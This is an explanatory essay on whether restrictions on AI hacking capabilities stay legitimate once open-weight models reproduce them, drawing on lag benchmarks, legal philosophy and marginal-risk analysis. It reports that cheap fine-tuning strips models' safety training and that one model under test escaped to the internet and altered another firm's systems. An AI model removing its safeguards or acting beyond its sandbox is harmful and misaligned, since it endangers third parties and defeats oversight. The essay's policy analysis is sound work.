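# Does regulating an AI capability stay legitimate once anyone can reproduce it?

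## Kinds of control and degrees of reproducibility

Governments and companies restrict many things that people or machines could otherwise do, such as copying banknotes, exporting strong encryption or breaking into computers. Each of these abilities is a capability, and a control is any legal or technical restriction on one. Controls usually begin while only a few people have the capability. Capabilities tend to spread, which is called diffusion, and critics then argue that the control is no longer justified because it still burdens honest people but no longer stops anyone else. This argument is much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but it has become pressing because AI capabilities can spread within a few months.

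Hacking is one example. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model with considerable skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model's inner workings private and let customers use it only through an interface the company ran, so it could watch for misuse and cut off access. In June the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, alter and run on a private machine. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the two models did about equally well on the same short hacking tasks. If a government had ordered Anthropic in March to sell that skill only to vetted customers, a determined person who hadn't been vetted could have got it elsewhere by July. The question is whether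 such an order would still be justified, and whether another kind of order would have lasted better.

### What a control can fall on

Much depends on what the rule controls. In the case of computer intrusion, a control on knowledge forbids people to publish or teach how an attack works. A control on copies allows the explanation but forbids them to pass on the finished product, such as an attack program or the file that makes up an AI model. If an attack needs an input that is hard to get, a government can restrict that input; for AI the usual candidate is the advanced chips on which companies train and run large models. A control on suppliers requires the businesses through which users get the capability to take precautions, for instance to check who the customer is or turn down certain requests. The law can also ignore the means and punish the harmful act, in this case entering someone's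 computer without permission.

Diffusion weakens these controls at very different rates. Nobody can take back a published explanation, and a file that ten thousand people hold is hardly easier to recall. A limit on chips still constrains users as long as they need the chips, however well they know the method. A supplier's duties matter while users still go through the supplier. A control point is a step like these, which users must still pass through and where someone can enforce a rule. Diffusion can remove one control point and leave another in place. The ban on intrusion never relied on scarcity, but it depends on the police finding the intruder. A single statute often covers several of these targets, so an objection that defeats its ban on copies may not affect the duties it places on suppliers.

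### What "anyone can reproduce it" can mean

The claim that anyone can reproduce a capability is just as vague. In the weakest sense, the method is public, and a person with the right training, equipment and patience could follow it. In a stronger sense, a working copy is public, so users no longer have to understand the method, but they still need something to run the copy on and some idea of what to do with it. In the strongest sense, anyone can produce the result without skill or special materials. A critic who says that a control restrains nobody has to show that something close to the strongest sense is true, and evidence that the method has been published is not enough to show that.

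Downloadable AI models mostly belong in the middle. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Even at half a byte per parameter, the file takes up 1.4 terabytes, dozens of times the working memory of a good laptop. Someone without a suitable machine can rent one or pay a hosting company to run the model. Either option is often cheap but not free, and makes the user dependent on a supplier again. Calling a capability reproducible is therefore not very informative without stating the price and level of skill required.

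### Legitimacy and effectiveness

A rule is legitimate if it has a good claim to be justified and to deserve obedience. Legitimacy differs from effectiveness. A law against theft deserves obedience even though thefts happen every day, and most people would think a permanent night curfew an abuse even though it might well reduce burglary. Legitimacy also differs from legal force, since courts can still apply a rule long after the reasons for it have gone.

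Theorists disagree about whether the claim to obedience comes from consent, fair procedure or good results. The argument from diffusion relies on good results, and many controls are justified by what they prevent. If a government restricts a hacking tool to prevent attacks and the restriction no longer prevents them, it still burdens security researchers, with no benefit to justify the burden. A law that punishes intrusion because it wrongs the victim keeps its justification, since the spread of hacking tools does not make the wrong any smaller. A control can also fail only partly. A restriction that stops one attacker in three still prevents some harm, which is why people who assess AI releases ask about marginal risk, the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what existing substitutes already allow.

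### How AI capabilities spread

The most direct route is to publish the model. A model's parameters are also called its weights, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. AISI lists several benefits: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular job and rely on it not to change, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban abusive users or withdraw the model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but users with the weights can often undo that training easily.

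Releasing a model's weights discloses less than open source requires. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. With most technologies, the method spreads first and working copies follow. AI developers often reverse this order by releasing a working model while keeping part of the method secret, so thousands of people can use and alter a model that very few of them could build.

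A developer can also train its model on the outputs of another developer's model, a technique called distillation. Some of a closed model's ability can then leak out through its answers to customers, although its weights never leave the company. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation and suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a data set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. If this explanation is right, a control on one supplier also slows the spread to others. But the same scores would appear if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking skills.

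Z.ai let GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, practise finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (the note a developer publishes alongside a model), and says hacking ability grew faster than it had expected. This kind of practice needs no access to a rival's model, so filters on the rival's outputs cannot prevent it.

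Falling prices also make a capability easier to reproduce. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models of a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, cost $12.50 and V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost $0.28. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual bills may differ. Harder work costs more. In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on a popular web browser for about $1,000 each (summarised in Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

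### How far behind the downloadable models are

The lag is the time between a capability's appearance in a closed model and its appearance in a downloadable one. AISI's July comparison is the most careful published attempt to measure it for hacking. One of its two parts is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as taking a program apart to see how it works. The tasks span four levels of difficulty, from 18 that suit a person with a technical background and little security experience to eight that typically require ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, on each attempt. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months earlier at all four levels. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

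The other part uses simulated networks. In the main one, "The Last Ones", a model that already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Combining the parts, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months. In its earlier internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

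AISI has less confidence in the longer lag because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The networks have no defenders, and an attacker who sets off an alarm faces no penalty. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly worse than they are. It also warned that the result could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. This was the most important limitation because those two models had changed what defenders had to worry about.

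Tests of the next open model, Kimi K3, suggested that the jump would be hard to copy. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran them together in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 reached it on none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one run out of ten.

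The two institutes call these results preliminary, and they base their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They also tested the American models with safeguards switched off. The public versions keep those safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a member of the public who wants help with an attack, the gap between the models is therefore narrower than the scores suggest, and on some requests Kimi K3 may be more useful despite being the weaker model.

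The security firm Irregular found that the gap varied even within hacking. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 did well on self-contained tasks and became the first open-weight model to solve one of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. Every publicly tested model had scored zero on those scenarios at the end of 2025. But Kimi K3 solved nothing in open-ended research against real targets.

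GLM-5.3 followed within weeks. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it could build complete attacks on its own, the ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview in April. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, but outside tests are consistent with their judgment. GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once in 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It also scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, compared with 157 for a closed model from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (Mantell and Stewart,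 *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The leading closed models had meanwhile reached 171, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones on hacking by 6 to 7 months, compared with AISI's 4 to 7, but most of the difference comes from how they count. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Epoch AI counted from the spring to late October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for about two months. By AISI's method, the same scores give a lag of 4 or 5 months.

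It is also unclear whether open models trail more on hacking than on other things. CAISI (2026) found a smaller gap on hacking, placing GLM-5.2 level with a model from February 2026 on hacking and with one from December 2025 overall. But Epoch AI's estimate that open models have trailed by only four months on average in general ability since January makes the hacking gap the larger one. The two gaps can also differ widely within a single model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3 95 days behind on a general index at its release, yet that same month it completed none of the 41 browser attacks. Evidence that open models have caught up in general is therefore poor evidence about any one dangerous skill, so a rule about hacking needs to be based on direct measurements of hacking ability.

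The newest general figures are Raschka's, from 3 December 2026. They compare models that the public could use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and defenders who treat it as time to prepare (an "adaptation buffer") cannot know in advance when that will happen. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The American government would therefore put the lag at about six months if it looked only at American models, but an attacker can download models from any country and has to wait only about three.

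## The argument that controls lose their justification

The AI reporter Tony Peng has made a short case against banning open-weight models. Published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would simply download the files. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, quotes Peng in order to disagree. People have used the same reasoning about guns, alcohol and encryption. It has two premises and a conclusion:

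1. A restriction is justified only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh its costs.
2. Once anyone can reproduce the capability, the restriction prevents no harm.
3. So the restriction is no longer justified.

The conclusion follows as long as the restriction burdens someone, and nearly every restriction does. Anyone who wants to keep a control once the capability has spread therefore has to reject one of the premises or show that it doesn't apply to that control.

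### The first premise: harm prevented against cost

The first premise is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on the government. Private citizens may do anything the law does not expressly prohibit, a presumption discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016). A government that forbids something owes people a reason, and it lacks one if the prohibition does no good.

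The share of harm a control must still prevent to justify its cost depends on how large the harm is. Let *H* be the harm that would occur each year without the control, *f* the fraction the control still prevents, and *C* its yearly cost to honest people. The benefit exceeds the cost if *f* × *H* > *C*, so *f* must exceed *C*/*H*. Suppose a restriction on a hacking tool costs researchers $5 million a year. If the attacks at stake would do $100 million of damage a year, the restriction must prevent more than 5% of that damage. If they would do $10 billion, it must prevent more than 0.05%.

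Diffusion lowers *f* but does not reduce *H*. If two capabilities spread equally far, the control on the more dangerous one may therefore still be worth having. Critics who want to reject a control whatever the stakes must claim that it prevents nothing at all, so that *f* is zero. The formula should also worry defenders of controls. Nobody can measure an *f* of 0.05%, and an official who is free to imagine a large enough catastrophe can use the formula to justify almost any burden.

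The premise also overlooks laws that rest on something other than a calculation of harm. Nearly every adult can punch a stranger, but that doesn't make the law against assault pointless. The law discourages people from doing it, and treats the punch as a wrong to the victim even when the threat of punishment fails. The same is true of the law against computer intrusion, which becomes more necessary as attacks get easier. By contrast, a rule that keeps a hacking tool from unvetted customers works only while the tool is hard to get. A critic who concludes that the law can do nothing about hacking because everyone has the tool has confused a restriction on a tool with a law against an act.

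Defenders of controls sometimes make the same mistake in reverse. MacCarthy answers Peng that governments have outlawed copyright infringement and child pornography even though the bans are hard to enforce. But each copy of an abusive image wrongs the child in it, whereas a file of model weights wrongs nobody until someone uses it. Defenders of a ban on the file therefore have to show that it prevents later harm. MacCarthy's other comparison, with guns, is closer because a gun also harms nobody until someone uses it, but that argument depends on whether gun bans reduce shootings. He asserts that they have greatly improved public safety but gives no figures.

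### The second premise: from "can" to "will"

The best defence of the second premise is that model weights are easy to copy. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, calls them "infinitely replicable at nearly zero marginal cost" and contrasts them with quantum computers, which need bulky refrigeration and shielding that an inspector can find. Unlike a gun that escapes a ban, one missed copy of a file may become millions.

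Even so, the premise is an inference from what people can do to what they will do. To act, a person must also want to do harm, know where to look, make some effort and be willing to risk being caught. MacCarthy doubts that banned weights would be easy to get. Most people download them from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an American ban could reach all of these companies. His argument is strong for models too big for a laptop, such as Kimi K3, but weaker for small ones. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see what the user is doing. MacCarthy also concedes that American law cannot easily reach facilities, companies and customers abroad.

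The second premise is therefore close to true for a determined person with a decent computer who wants a small model, but much less true for someone with a passing impulse and no machine that can run a large one. Estimating how many people fall into each group, and how long a control delays them, requires a separate calculation.

American Prohibition is the best-known attempt to ban something that people could make at home. From January 1920 to December 1933, the Constitution outlawed making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. The method was ancient, and any grocer sold the ingredients. Illegal sales leave no records, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption using deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis. They found that drinking first fell to about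 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% of that level within several years.

Each side can use these estimates. Almost anyone could have gone on drinking, yet at the end of the 1920s Americans were still drinking about a third less than before Prohibition. But the ban also weakened quickly as suppliers organized. Miron and Zwiebel found that consumption just after repeal was about the same as in Prohibition's last years, which suggests that by then the law was reducing drinking very little. The Depression complicates that comparison, since many people in 1934 could not afford to drink much, and consumption took about a decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. The estimates are also indirect. They rely on cirrhosis, which takes years to develop, and on arrests for drunkenness, which depend on how the police behave.

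Meanwhile, the federal government gave up its liquor taxes and paid for agents to enforce Prohibition, criminal gangs took over what had been a legal industry, and some drinkers died from industrial alcohol that manufacturers had poisoned under federal rules to make it undrinkable. The claim that the ban did nothing was false for most of the time it was in force. If drinking really did fall by a third, the good argument for repeal was that the ban was too expensive and did too much harm.

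### Futility and displacement

The claim that a control achieves nothing is an old kind of political argument. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture he later expanded into *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman (1988) sorted the standard objections to social reform into three theses. The futility thesis is that a reform changes nothing important, the perversity thesis is that it has the opposite of its intended effect, and the jeopardy thesis is that it endangers an earlier achievement. Hirschman took most of his examples from conservatives, but he added that anyone out of power tends to argue in these ways.

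Sorting an argument into a type does not refute it, as the Mises Review objected. Hirschman's scheme is still useful because it shows which objections are incompatible. A policy can hardly have no effect and also a terrible one, and he noticed that the two complaints usually come from different critics. The blog post *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013) recounts his example of American welfare. Some critics held that benefits gave the poor a reason not to work, and others held that the money went to the middle class, in which case it could not have changed how the poor behaved.

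Futility is also a surprisingly weak reason for doing nothing. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, observed that "this will have no important consequences" deters people much less than "this will have dreadful ones". The blog's author used to collect signatures for political prisoners and met people who refused because a petition couldn't make a difference. But if signing and not signing are equally useless, uselessness is no reason to refuse. An ineffective control is objectionable only because of the harm or expense it causes, so a futility argument depends mostly on those burdens, which critics often mention last.

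Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, presents the fullest recent version of the argument as applied to AI, and he relies much less on futility. He argues that restricting open-weight models displaces risk when governments provide no supervised alternative. He expects people to use AI through informal channels, poorer countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and demand to move to suppliers outside Western regulation. In Hirschman's terms this is closer to perversity, because activity that someone can now audit would move to places where nobody can.

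The claims that a ban is futile and that it displaces users can both be true only if they concern different people, because a ban that changed nobody's behavior would displace nobody. Perhaps determined attackers ignore the ban, while hospitals, start-ups and the ministries of countries without their own data centers change their plans. In that case the ban does little good and much harm, and the argument against it is a good one. But a critic who makes this argument has admitted that the ban changes what many people do, and must then explain why none of them would have misused the capability.

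Gomes's evidence suggests displacement but doesn't show how large the effect is. He cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is less than Nvidia was selling in a single day, and the figure doesn't measure how many chips the controls kept out. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. An organization counts towards that figure if a few people break the rule, even if thousands follow it. Stout has better evidence that a control can undermine itself, from a study of a 2007 American export rule aimed at China. The rule reduced imports of the listed goods in the short term. It also pushed the affected Chinese companies to spend more on research and file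 more patents in the restricted technologies, which hastened the diffusion that would make the rule useless.

Gomes still accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He compares model weights to encryption software, which the United States failed to contain in the 1990s, and wants controls to move to chips, which are physical objects. He also thinks restriction works better when people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidized, monitored cloud computing. His argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on copies alone than against one combined with lawful access.

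Critics also make the narrower claim that government testing of an open model's safeguards is futile because users can remove them. Gomes reports an experiment in which ten malicious training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The experiment worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as on an open one. MacCarthy replies to the critics that safeguards on closed models can fail too, and that nobody takes that as a reason to leave them out. The comparison makes open models look better than they should, however, because only a company that still runs its own model can catch a customer retraining it in this way.

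The critics are right about attackers but overlook everyone else. MacCarthy's better reply is that much of the harm involves no malicious intent. During security testing in 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt the later version from the same tests. An ordinary business that downloads a model will leave its safeguards alone, so testing them protects that business and everyone connected to it. Tests can also cover the model with its safeguards removed, which would show defenders what attackers are about to have.

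### Unfairness to people who obey

Peng also complains that even if a ban stopped a few attackers, it would put the whole burden on people who were never going to attack anyone. Opponents of gun control make the same complaint when they predict that only outlaws will have guns.

The argument finds philosophical support in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that duties to society rest on reciprocity. Citizens who know that officials will not count their ballots have little duty to vote, because the duty depends on what other people do. Fuller concluded that when cooperation breaks down badly enough, people no longer have duties whose only purpose was to maintain it. A security researcher can apply this reasoning to a useful tool she gave up as her share of a general effort to keep it from criminals. If criminals now have the tool, her sacrifice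 no longer serves that purpose and leaves her worse equipped than they are.

Fuller, however, released people only from duties that had no other reason behind them. The researcher owes it to a hospital and its patients not to break into the hospital's computers, no matter how many others do. Nor is she released when a restriction only partly fails. If the restriction still stops some attackers, her restraint still serves a purpose, and the remaining question is whether she bears too much of the burden.

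Showing that a rule is unfair also doesn't settle whether to loosen it or extend it. In August 2026, according to MacCarthy, the American government's voluntary safety review covered closed models and apparently left out open ones. A closed developer could fairly complain that its open competitors were not held to the same standard. Either abolishing the review or extending it to open models, as MacCarthy wants, would remove that unfairness. If a rule is unfair to researchers, licensing them would fix the problem without giving the tool to everyone. The complaint of unfairness is strongest against a ban that allows no exceptions, and a government can often meet it by redesigning the rule.

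### Rules that officials cannot enforce evenly

Fuller also thought that a ruler could fail to make law at all. He listed eight requirements for governing by rules. The rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and practicable, and officials should act in line with the rules they have announced. The last two seem to matter after diffusion, because a rule that nobody can follow is not practicable, and officials who apply a rule only now and then are not acting in line with it.

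The practicability objection fails in most cases. Fuller was concerned with laws that require the impossible of the people subject to them, and people can refrain from downloading a file, even if the police can't catch everyone who does. The remaining question is whether practice would match the rule. Catching few offenders is different from choosing which ones to pursue. Most drivers who speed escape a fine, but the speed limit is still law as long as the police treat those they catch alike. The trouble starts when a ban covers so many people that prosecutors must pick a few. Fuller used the example of gambling, where a legislator who can't define the harmful kind may ban all of it and trust prosecutors to leave harmless players alone. He thought the spread of this selective enforcement was dangerous. A ban on a model that half a million people have already downloaded would give prosecutors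 the same choice, and they could use it against people the government dislikes.

Something like this is already happening in American policy on Chinese models. Stout points out that the usual legal tools are poorly suited to restricting them. Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what Americans may export to it, but doesn't stop them from downloading its published model. Freely published software generally falls outside the export regulations. A ban under emergency powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on to block parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, predicts that officials may instead create a vague "regulatory risk" around the Chinese models, so that cautious companies avoid them. Because this would not be a written rule, companies could not look it up or challenge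 it in court. Dislike of Chinese competition may explain the tactic just as well as diffusion does, but officials have more reason to use hints and threats when a written ban would not work.

How much uneven enforcement counts against a control depends on how much weight one gives the rule of law. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz regarded the rule of law as only one of the virtues a legal system may have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that view, a government could reasonably accept some uneven enforcement to prevent a pandemic but not to prevent software copying. Uneven enforcement is also a reason to choose a target that officials can police evenly, such as a few dozen hosting companies instead of millions of users.

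### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The fourth version excuses a person or company instead of attacking a rule. A developer about to publish a dangerous model says that a rival will soon publish an equivalent, so its own release adds nothing. This reasoning holds only if the rival really does publish, at the same time and with an equally capable model. Given AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months on hacking, a developer who had published a model as capable as the best closed ones would have been right that rivals would follow, but still responsible for several months of extra exposure.

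The excuse that somebody else will publish the model can also become true because companies act on it. Suppose three companies could each publish the model, and each would hold back if it trusted the other two to do the same. If each assumes that somebody else will publish, all three publish, and each can then point to the others as proof. A rule that binds all three removes the excuse, which is one of the better arguments for having rules. Such a rule does not bind a fourth company abroad. For that case, MacCarthy proposes an agreement with China on a few narrow dangers, with access to the American market as leverage.

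Philosophers have also asked whether the excuse works even when every prediction in it is correct. In a well-known 1973 example, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do it faster. If only results count, George should accept. Williams thought this left out people's special responsibility for what they themselves do. Many readers agree with him, and under ordinary criminal law a court would not acquit a getaway driver because another driver was available. Williams's point is less useful to legislators, who have to decide whether to stop everyone. For that decision, it matters a great deal whether the harm will happen anyway.

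### Where reproducibility enters in Raz and in the courts

Raz's account of authority, which he called the service conception, connects a control's effectiveness with its claim to obedience. One person has authority over another when the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first than by relying on her own judgment. The first person's directions should reflect those reasons, and while the authority lasts, the directions replace her own weighing of them.

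Suppose an engineer has good reason not to help criminals attack hospitals. In March the government orders her not to share a new attack tool. Officials have tested it and know who is looking for it, so she is more likely to avoid helping criminals if she obeys than if she guesses. By July the tool is on public servers in several countries. Keeping her copy to herself protects no hospital, and her colleagues need it to test their defences. Obeying no longer helps her do what she already had reason to do, so the government's authority over her on this matter lapses. Its authority over others may last longer, because an agency that measures how far a capability has spread knows more than most citizens, who may hear that a tool is "everywhere" when the public version barely works.

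Raz's account has critics, and he later modified parts of it in *The Problem of Authority* while defending the rest. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objected that acting better under someone's direction is the wrong kind of reason for giving that person authority. Good financial advice, for example, doesn't give the adviser a right to command. In *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, Rondel (2012) argued that the account can't explain why democratic decisions should bind people regardless of their results. If Rondel is right, a control passed by an elected legislature may still deserve obedience after it has stopped working. Diffusion would then be a reason for the legislature to repeal the control, and the engineer would have to comply until then.

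In Germany, Canada and many other countries, a court reviewing a restriction on a right first checks that its aim is legitimate, then applies a three-step proportionality test. The restriction must be suitable, meaning that it contributes something to the aim, and necessary, meaning that no milder measure would achieve the aim equally well. Finally, the court weighs what the restriction achieves against the burden it imposes.

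In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights applied a less formal version of this reasoning to a case about secrets that had spread. The British government had obtained injunctions in 1986 that stopped newspapers from printing allegations by Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer. In July 1987 an American publisher brought out his memoir, *Spycatcher*, and British travellers could carry copies home. The court accepted the injunctions up to the end of that month but held that continuing them afterwards violated freedom of expression. The ban's wording and the newspapers it covered had hardly changed, but the secrets were now on sale in American bookshops, so the interest in keeping them secret had mostly gone.

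A court can apply the same steps to an order that made a company sell a model's hacking capability only to vetted customers. After diffusion, the order fails on suitability only if it no longer stops or slows anyone, which is rare. Necessity is harder to satisfy. When no other source exists, a strict order may keep out attackers whom milder measures would let through. Once a free substitute is available, many of those attackers will use it, and the strict order may achieve little more than a duty to monitor accounts and close the abusive ones. If so, the milder measure has to replace it, even though the strict order still does some good. If the order survives that comparison, the court weighs its benefits against its burdens, and needs an estimate of how many would-be attackers the order still holds back and what they would otherwise have done.

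## Whom a restriction still delays

To make that estimate, an assessor can start from the marginal risk of releasing the model, which is the risk it adds beyond that of closed models, web search and other existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard six-step method for assessing this risk. The assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, the harm they already do without open models, and the defences that already limit that harm. She then looks for evidence that open models increase that harm, considers how well defenders could adapt, and states her assumptions.

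Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found gaps in six. The gaps did not make the studies wrong, but the studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for the job and defenders could use the same ones. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop takes skill, but an open image model adapted to a particular person takes almost none and runs on a phone.

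Their conclusion about software flaws has not held up well. They assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not give attackers the advantage, but by August 2026 anyone with the right hardware could download a model that built complete attacks on its own. Their conclusion about images has held up better because it depended on how little skill the new tool required.

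The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, adopted the idea of marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights add to the risk from comparable closed models, from other technologies, and from existing open models. Under the last condition, each new model looks less risky as more open models come out. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another. It also pointed out that most evidence comes from models that are already public, so proof that a restriction was needed may arrive too late.

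### Which substitutes to count

Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the damage criminals could do with the models already available, and a regulator treats 5% as tolerable. After twenty releases, criminals could do 2.65 times the original damage, even though every release passed the test. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this the "boiling frog" effect. A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make any increase look small by releasing in smaller steps.

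The usual remedy is to measure from a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers often fail to specify which they use. A government needs both. The pre-AI baseline shows whether the total danger has become intolerable, which might justify spending on defences or a rule for every developer. But restricting one new model does not remove those already available, so only the post-AI baseline shows what that restriction would prevent.

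The current baseline is also easy to abuse. By October 2025, six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, reserved the right to relax their precautions if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that this would leave the total risk unchanged, because a company can seldom judge a rival's model accurately, attackers can combine two models with different strengths, and some harms grow with the number of users. With either baseline, an assessor should state the increase in risk in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

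### Who would have got it anyway

Marginal risk combines everyone's behavior, so it can hide which people a restriction affects. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) looks at attackers separately. It followed OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that partial publication was futile.

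Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, which they called "counterfactual possession". The attacker might work it out alone or get it from other attackers. Another research group might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A second question was whether the attacker could use the knowledge. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone".

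Whom a restriction still delays depends on what is published. A scientific insight mostly helps people just short of discovering it. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could have written it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train a model, and a finished attack program helps almost anyone. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against judging a restriction by its effect on the most capable attackers. Two Brown students with a good education in computer science reproduced GPT-2, for example, but that is poor evidence that a spammer with no training could.

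### How long each group has to wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) also accounts for time. A sophisticated adversary, such as a state hacking team, keeps looking for an adequate substitute, another route to the capability that is good enough for its purpose. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, also look for substitutes. An opportunistic misuser would do harm if it were easy but won't work hard for the means. The paper compares four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving selected defenders a head start before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with almost none.

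Each group that looks for a substitute has a rate, λ, at which it finds one. In the model the chance of success is the same every day, so a group with a rate of 0.5 a year waits two years on average. The probability that it has a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Commey also discounts the future at a rate ρ, set at 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70% of access today. Adding up all the time a group can expect to have the capability under a restriction, with later time counting for less, gives its discounted access:

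*A* = 1/ρ − 1/(λ + ρ) = λ/(ρ(λ + ρ))

Someone who had the capability from the first day would score 1/ρ, or 2.86. The score rises with λ, so a restriction favors whichever group finds substitutes faster. If adversaries find them faster, the restriction gives them a lead over the defenders.

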